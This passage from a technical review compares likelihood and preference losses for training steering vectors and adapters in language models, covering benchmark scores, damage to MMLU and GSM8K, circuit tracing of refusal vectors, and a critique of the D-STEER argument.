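The order of the losses never changes, but RePS's average lead over likelihood training falls from 0.115 with sampled factors to 0.054 with a trained factor and 0.048 with prompt-only vectors. On all three models, a likelihood-trained vector also scores higher when applied only to the prompt than when applied to every token. The prompt-only version narrowly beats RePS with sampled factors on Gemma-2-2B, and beats it by 0.10 on Qwen. A developer who has examples of wanted responses but no rejected ones could therefore gain as much by changing how the vector is applied as by collecting rejected responses.

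The lead may have shrunk because likelihood training gains more from a good fixed factor, or because the preference loss changed along with the factor. Bao and colleagues label the loss in the last two groups SimPO, but they describe it as the positive half of RePS, without the half that trains suppression. RePS might also have gained more if it had kept that half. Training the full RePS loss with a learned factor, or only its positive half with sampled factors, would separate the two explanations. No run in the table tests SimPO's fixed target margin.

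The small remaining lead fits the earlier calculation that the positive half of RePS is close to likelihood training with unequally weighted examples when the RePS weight uses summed log-likelihoods.

Differences in training length also complicate the comparison. On the Gemma-2 models, the search fixed the batch size at 12 for likelihood and 6 for the preference loss, so the preference loss made twice as many updates in each pass. For prompt-only vectors on Gemma-2-9B, the preference loss had 288 updates and likelihood had 72. On Qwen, the preference loss had only 72 updates to likelihood's 144 but still led by 0.053, so extra updates can't fully explain its advantage. Extra updates also lengthen training. On Gemma-2-2B, training one vector took about 1.5 minutes with likelihood and up to 8 minutes with the preference loss.

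Noise matters more now that the gaps are smaller. Bao and colleagues repeated the RePS evaluation on Gemma-2-9B with different random splits between the instructions that select the factor and those that test it. The scores ranged from 0.831 to 0.906 and averaged 0.877. Their published comparison also uses a single training seed. The gap of 0.033 on Gemma-2-2B could be due to chance, though it would be odd for the same loss to come out ahead by chance in every comparison.

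### Damage to other abilities

A higher steering score can come with worse performance on other tasks. Bao and colleagues tested the models with trained-factor vectors on shortened versions of MMLU and of GSM8K, the grade-school maths test. The percentages are averages over 50 concepts.

| Vector and loss | MMLU, 2B | MMLU, 9B | MMLU, Qwen | GSM8K, 2B | GSM8K, 9B | GSM8K, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
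| No steering | 54.0 | 74.0 | 74.0 | 79.0 | 93.0 | 97.0 |
| Every token, likelihood | 41.5 | 54.2 | 41.1 | 10.7 | 8.6 | 6.6 |
| Every token, one-way loss | 37.8 | 41.3 | 39.2 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 6.9 |
| Four prompt tokens, likelihood | 52.9 | 55.4 | 58.4 | 50.5 | 68.4 | 78.2 |
| Four prompt tokens, one-way loss | 51.3 | 56.2 | 59.2 | 50.3 | 66.8 | 79.2 |

When the vector acts on every token, the preference loss usually does more damage than likelihood training, with a gap of nearly 13 points on MMLU for Gemma-2-9B. When the vector acts only on the prompt, scores under the two losses are within two points of each other. Under either loss, a vector that acts on every token almost destroys the models' ability to solve maths problems. Some damage is hard to avoid when a model has to mention a concept such as casinos while doing arithmetic, and a written prompt asking for the concept also lowered Gemma-2-2B's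 GSM8K score, to 61.0.

For vectors applied to every token, the preference loss may lead in steering partly because it produces stronger vectors, which also do more damage to the model's general ability. Bao and colleagues reduced these vectors to 80 and 50 per cent of their trained strength, but the trade-off between general ability and resistance to prompts that forbid the concept remained. A fair test of the losses would compare steering scores at the same level of damage.

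Prompt-only vectors shift only four tokens, which have less influence on the response when the prompt is long. The GSM8K prompts are about 1,000 tokens long. On Gemma-2-2B, the steering score on these prompts was 0.36 for likelihood and 0.39 for the preference loss, compared with 0.66 and 0.70 for vectors applied to every token. On Qwen, the prompt-only vectors did better than the every-token vectors, at 1.04 and 1.08 against 0.75 and 0.90. The preference loss also scored higher in all six of these comparisons, by 0.03 to 0.15.

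### What a constant vector can't do

A constant vector adds the same shift whether the model is writing praise or a complaint, while the shift from a low-rank adapter can depend on the text so far. In principle, this difference matters more for a margin loss than for a likelihood loss.

In a simplified case, a shift of 1 in the activations raises the log-likelihood of the praise by 2 and that of the complaint by 3. A constant shift s changes the margin by 2s − 3s = −s, so DPO makes s negative, and both responses become less likely. An input-dependent edit could apply one shift, a, while the model processes the praise and another, b, while it processes the complaint. The margin then changes by 2a − 3b, so DPO can raise a and lower b, making the praise more likely and the complaint less likely. Likelihood training maximizes only the praise term, 2a, so the shift's effect on the complaint doesn't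 influence it.

The same freedom lets an adapter reduce the margin loss without making the model less likely to begin a complaint. The two responses are identical until their first different word, so an edit that depends only on the preceding text can't treat them differently before then. After that word, the adapter can learn to recognise a complaint and make the rest of it improbable, which increases the margin. Likelihood training doesn't encourage this, because it never processes the complaint.

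LoReFT, as Wu and colleagues use it, can't use this shortcut, even though it is input-dependent. It edits only prompt tokens, which both responses share, so it can adapt to the question but not to the response so far. Soft prompts and prompt-only vectors have the same limitation.

The AxBench results don't show the predicted advantage for margin losses with LoRA. BiPO scored about as badly with LoRA as with a vector. Across the four Gemma-2 sets, RePS led likelihood by an average of 0.070 with vectors, 0.074 with LoRA and 0.019 with LoReFT. The small lead with LoReFT is weak evidence for the argument, because a constant vector can't distinguish the responses either, yet RePS's lead with vectors is nearly as large as with LoRA.

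In Xu and colleagues' smaller comparison, which introduced SPLIT, RePS leads likelihood training on AxBench for both models. The lead is smallest with a vector, larger with LoRA and largest with a direct weight update. But for power-seeking answers, RePS does worse than likelihood training on both models with a direct weight update, so the pattern may be specific to the ten AxBench concepts or due to noise.

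More flexible edits may be unnecessary for concepts like these. Wu and colleagues tried adding a small trained layer that computes a separate steering factor for each token, and found no significant gain. Bao and colleagues found that even a rank-1 version of representation finetuning could overfit the 72 training examples on Gemma-2-2B, so that the model used the concept when answering the training instructions but not new ones. Bao and colleagues suspect that a rank-4 edit learns spurious patterns because inserting a concept needs only one direction. Gröger and colleagues found that the constant part of an adapter keeps most of its benefit, which also supports this view, although their tasks were different.

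### Adapters, soft prompts and an added layer outside AxBench

Outside AxBench, the best-matched comparison of DPO and likelihood training on an adapter is the translation study that introduced CPO, where plain DPO did slightly worse. In the pronunciation study, likelihood training alone and SimPO with a likelihood term performed almost equally. But translation and pronunciation grading have much narrower targets than most steering tasks.

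Comparing adapters is also difficult when the number of training steps sets their strength, as in *Psychological Steering in LLMs*. Adapters trained with different losses for the same number of steps could easily differ in strength, so comparing them would not separate the effect of the loss from the effect of steering strength.

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models*, insert a new layer before a model's first layer and train only that layer with DPO. They initialize its output matrices to zero, so before training it passes its input through unchanged. This is a much larger intervention than a steering vector. In Llama-3.1-8B, such a layer has about 218 million parameters, over 50,000 times as many as a steering vector of the same width.

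At test time, the model processes the input both with and without the new layer and mixes the two sets of logits:

λ × (logits with the layer) + (1 − λ) × (logits without it).

λ works like a steering factor, but it acts on the outputs instead of the activations. The table shows win rates on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of open-ended requests, and accuracy on GSM8K, both in per cent.

| λ | Llama-3.1-8B, Arena-Hard | Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B, Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K |
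|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 | 57.0 | 8.3 | 82.2 |
| 0.5 | 14.0 | 60.1 | 30.5 | 77.8 |
| 1 | 24.4 | 60.7 | 45.1 | 72.7 |
| 1.5 | 29.8 | 57.9 | 50.8 | 69.0 |
| 2 | 34.3 | 54.7 | 50.3 | 65.5 |

DPO on all the weights reached 26.2 per cent on Arena-Hard for Llama and 45.5 for Qwen. The same added layer looks worse than that baseline at λ = 0.5, about equal at 1 and better at 2. Each increase in λ also lowers Qwen's maths accuracy, while Llama's first rises and then falls.

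The row that Zhu and colleagues call SFT, another name for plain likelihood training, is the starting model at λ = 0, after likelihood training of all its weights on a different dataset. Its Arena-Hard scores are far lower than DPO's, but the gap is not evidence about which loss suits the added layer, because the row doesn't test a version of that layer trained with likelihood.

No published experiment appears to train either a single added layer or a soft prompt with both kinds of loss on the same responses. For the added layer, a matched test would be to train a second copy by plain likelihood on the chosen responses from the same pairs, then compare the two copies, including their maths scores, over a range of λ.

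## What each loss leaves in the learned vector

When two losses produce vectors with different steering scores, the vectors may point in different directions in activation space, or in roughly the same direction with one fitted better than the other. Telling these cases apart requires comparing the vectors themselves. Wu and colleagues did this for likelihood-trained and RePS-trained vectors, partly to find out why RePS scores higher.

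### Similar directions, different detectors

Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, whatever their lengths. Two random vectors with 2,000 coordinates usually have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero. Wu and colleagues found high cosines between the two losses' vectors for the same concept, so these vectors point in mostly the same direction. They didn't compare vectors trained with the same loss from different random seeds, which would show how much of the remaining difference comes from the loss.

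They also read the vectors through the output layer, a technique called the logit lens. Multiplying a vector by the unembedding matrix gives every token a score, and the highest-scoring tokens are those the vector would promote most if it acted at the end of the model. For a gambling vector, "casino" and "poker" might rank near the top. For vectors from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, the two losses gave similar top and bottom tokens.

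The losses did differ in concept detection, where likelihood-trained vectors did better on the Gemma-2 models. In this task, the researchers use the vector to score how strongly a concept is present in a text the model reads, without changing the model. They measure success by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Wu and colleagues take the result as support for their hypothesis that likelihood training finds better directions for the low-level meaning of words.

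Two vectors with a high cosine similarity can differ a lot in how well they detect a concept. Suppose activations have two coordinates. The first is 2 for texts about gambling and 0 for others, and the second varies with writing style, with a standard deviation of 5. The vector (1, 0) separates the texts perfectly. The vector (0.9, 0.44) has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with it, but its score also varies with style, which lowers the AUROC to about 0.72. If the later layers ignored the second coordinate, the two vectors would steer almost equally well.

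The detection result is a little surprising, because the suppression half of RePS should reward directions that are active while the model reads about the concept. But if the code uses summed log-likelihoods, this half has very little influence. Training length may also contribute, since on Gemma-2-2B RePS made six times as many updates as likelihood training and its vectors may have overfit the 72 pairs more.

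### Breakdown at high factors

Wu and colleagues also tested the vectors at steering factors above their useful range. In their example, the user asks which herbs can be dried, the concept is positive sentiment, and the factor is 40. The model mentions no herbs with either vector. With the RePS vector, it writes broken but connected phrases about joyful gatherings, music and sunshine. With the likelihood vector, it writes scattered small words such as "is" and "that", with "delightful" and "joyful" repeated among them.

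They report the same pattern for all concepts and conclude that RePS vectors work at the level of whole sequences, while likelihood vectors are closer to the embeddings of individual words. The similar top tokens under the logit lens don't fit this conclusion well, since vectors this different should promote different tokens.

The judge's fluency marks followed similar trends for both losses, so they didn't reflect the difference. This may be partly because the scale has only three values. Both answers about herbs would probably get a 0, although one is closer to English than the other.

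The comparison also multiplies both vectors by the same factor, so if one vector is longer, a factor of 40 shifts the activations further. Wu and colleagues don't separately report the lengths of the vectors trained with each loss. Rescaling both vectors to the same length before raising the factor would show whether the breakdowns differ in kind.

### Three refusal vectors, much the same pathways

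Vectors can also differ in which parts of the model carry their effect. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) traced these parts for refusal vectors. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B, the paper compared a difference-in-means vector, a likelihood-trained vector and a preference-trained vector, all at the same layer within each model. The vectors were about equally effective, although the cosines between them were only 0.10 to 0.42. Adding any one of them made both models refuse at least 97 per cent of harmless requests.

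Cheng and colleagues' preference loss was the positive half of RePS, except that they shrank the weight on the chosen response with a small multiplier, 0.02 for Gemma and 0.00001 for Llama. If the multiplier applies to the whole log-likelihood gap, a gap of 150 nats gives a weight of 3 for Gemma or 1 for Llama instead of 150. The rejected response then matters much more, which may be one reason these vectors are less alike than Wu and colleagues' were. But the selected Gemma vectors also came from different seeds, and the likelihood vector was trained for eight passes through the data, while the preference vector was trained for one.

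To trace a vector's effect, Cheng and colleagues treat the model as a network of connections between its components. The main components are attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLPs, which process each token separately. The method has four steps:

1. Run the model on the same text with and without the vector.
2. Find the positions in the response where the two runs favour different next tokens, and measure the difference between those tokens' logits.
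3. Estimate how much each connection contributes to the change in that difference.
4. Keep the most important connections, which together form a circuit.

They then tested each circuit by letting only its connections carry the steered activations and setting all others to their unsteered values. For the difference-in-means vector, about 10 per cent of Gemma's 8,790 connections after the steering layer were enough to recover 85 per cent of the effect. In Llama, it took about 11 per cent of 124,441 connections.

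When circuits from two vectors differed in size, the larger one contained about 90 per cent or more of the smaller one's connections. Steering with one vector through a circuit found for another recovered most of the effect, while random circuits of twice the size recovered less than 10 per cent.

The table shows where the strongest connections lead, as percentages of the top 100 in Gemma and the top 1,000 in Llama.

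| Model and vector | Attention queries and keys | Attention values | MLPs | Output layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, difference-in-means | 0 | 16 | 50 | 34 |
| Gemma, likelihood | 0 | 12 | 57 | 31 |
| Gemma, preference | 1 | 13 | 48 | 38 |
| Llama, difference-in-means | 7.5 | 31.9 | 52.8 | 7.8 |
| Llama, likelihood | 7.6 | 32.5 | 51.6 | 8.3 |
| Llama, preference | 10.8 | 33.0 | 47.3 | 8.9 |

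Queries and keys determine which earlier tokens a head attends to, and values determine what it takes from them. All three vectors act mainly through the values and the MLPs, and the results differ far more between the two models than between the losses. In another test with the difference-in-means vector alone, on these models and Qwen3-8B, holding the attention scores at their unsteered levels reduced performance by about 9 per cent on average, while holding the values fixed reduced it by 64 per cent.

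The losses led to some smaller differences. Cheng and colleagues passed each vector through the value and output matrices of individual heads before applying the logit lens. One late head in Gemma gave words related to harm for the difference-in-means and preference vectors, but not for the likelihood vector. Another head gave words for forbidding with all three. The logit lens gave only unrelated fragments when applied directly to Gemma's likelihood vector, although that vector steered as well as the others. The logit lens can miss most of what a vector does, so Wu and colleagues' similar rankings are weaker evidence than their cosines.

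The overlap might be high simply because any strong vector added at that layer travels through many of the same connections, whatever behaviour it controls. Testing this would require a comparison with a vector for an unrelated behaviour, not just with random circuits. Cheng and colleagues studied only refusal, at one layer per model. The three vectors also weren't fully independent, because a model steered with the difference-in-means vector generated some of the responses used to train the other two.

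### Why dissimilar vectors can have the same effect

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) explains mathematically why vectors with low cosine similarity can steer a model in similar ways. To a first approximation, some directions have no effect on the later layers, so adding one to a steering vector doesn't change the output. For example, if only the first of two coordinates affects the later layers, (1, 0) and (1, 3) have the same effect, although their cosine similarity is only 0.32.

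Much of each refusal vector seems to contribute little to steering. Cheng and colleagues could zero out about 85 per cent of the coordinates in Gemma, and about 96 per cent in Llama, and keep most of the steering effect. The three vectors also shared more of their most important coordinates than chance would predict.

Other experiments also suggest that vectors with different directions can have similar effects. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that vectors built from the same data but with different prompt formats had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, yet tended to work well or badly on the same datasets. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) built vectors that make a model's written reasoning acknowledge a hint in the question. On Gemma-3-12B, two methods that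 average activations and two that train on likelihood all raised the rate of acknowledgement on MMLU questions by 24 to 28 percentage points.

Nguyen and colleagues also found one vector that worked on other datasets even though it did not point in the same direction as the vectors trained on those datasets. On Qwen-3.5-9B, vectors from different datasets were moderately similar even though steering had little effect. A low cosine similarity between the vectors from two losses is therefore poor evidence that the vectors affect the model differently.

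### Does DPO learn only a steering vector?

Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *D-STEER*, make a much broader claim. They argue that DPO amounts to adding a steering vector even when it trains a model's own weights, and that it teaches a model to behave differently without changing what it believes. Their argument starts with two candidate next tokens after the same prompt. If h is the activation at the last layer, and e₊ and e₋ are the two tokens' lists in the unembedding matrix, then

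log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x) = h·(e₊ − e₋).

The gradient with respect to h is e₊ − e₋ for every prompt, as in the example of "No" over "Never". Raina and colleagues infer that DPO pushes all activations in approximately one direction, so the trained model is close to the original plus a fixed vector.

The equation is correct, because the softmax's normalising term is the same for both tokens and cancels. But the direction depends on the pair of tokens. "Superb" minus "awful" is a different vector from "Yes" minus "No", and training data contain thousands of such pairs. The pushes add up to one main direction only if these differences have a lot in common, and the equation doesn't show that they do.

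Longer responses cause another difficulty. As *MetaSteer* points out, the equation holds exactly only where the two responses first diverge. After that, for token t of the chosen response, the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the activation there is

e_yₜ − Σⱼ pⱼ eⱼ,

the token's own list minus the average list of the tokens the model expected. This can point in a new direction at every position, and there is no matching rejected token to subtract.

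The derivation also changes at earlier layers, where most steering vectors act. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the last activation with respect to an earlier one, the gradient at the earlier activation is Jᵀ(e₊ − e₋). J depends on the text, so even a fixed pair of tokens can produce different directions for different prompts. When DPO trains the weights instead, a change in a weight matrix shifts each activation by an amount that also depends on the matrix's input.

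Even where the derivation works, it doesn't distinguish DPO from plain likelihood training. Suppose only two tokens are plausible, and the wanted one has probability p. The likelihood gradient with respect to h is then

e₊ − p e₊ − (1 − p)e₋ = (1 − p)(e₊ − e₋).

Likelihood training gives the same direction as DPO in this case, so if the argument showed that DPO learns only a steering vector, it would show the same for likelihood training.

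Raina and colleagues used DPO to train a Llama model with seven billion parameters, then measured how its last-layer activation changed for each of a set of new prompts. Most of these changes had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.96 with their average. The second-strongest direction among the changes was typically less than a tenth as strong as the first. This is good evidence for a large common shift at the last layer.

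It is weaker evidence that nothing else changed, because at a cosine of 0.94, the part of a change perpendicular to the average is still about a third as long as the whole change. Raina and colleagues also subtracted the average shift from the trained model's activations and nearly recovered the original behaviour. This test adds little to the cosines, because if every activation has moved by roughly the same vector, subtracting that vector must return each activation to near its starting point.

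They also use one symbol for both the average shift and the difference e₊ − e₋, without showing that the two are equal. The experiment doesn't include a model trained by plain likelihood on the same chosen responses, so a large common shift could be typical of fine-tuning in general. This is plausible because Gröger and colleagues found that a constant shift keeps most of an adapter's benefit.

DPO can also produce shifts that vary with the context when the intervention allows it. *MetaSteer* trains one set of low-rank adapters with DPO on pairs from many concepts, and the resulting shifts match difference-in-means directions more closely for some concepts than for others. A single steering vector adds the same direction in every context, whichever loss is used to train it.

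### A preference or a topic

In AxBench, the chosen response is the one that mentions the concept, so a vector that makes the model favour chosen responses has to promote the concept. For these vectors, it is therefore hard to maintain the contrast that Wu and colleagues draw, in their breakdown example, between injecting concepts and injecting preferences. The two losses produce vectors with similar directions and top tokens, which suggests that both vectors mainly promote the concept. The detection results would fit a RePS vector that captures something less tied to the topic, but they would also fit a noisier version of the same direction.

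A better test would use pairs in which both responses share a topic. For example, both responses to a request for a restaurant review could describe a casino restaurant, one with praise and the other with complaints. Likelihood training should produce a vector that represents casinos as well as praise, because the frozen model would rarely write about a casino unprompted. A loss that weights the two responses about equally should cancel much of the casino component and keep the praise. If so, the resulting vector should detect praise well and casinos poorly, and adding it should make reviews more positive without making them about casinos.
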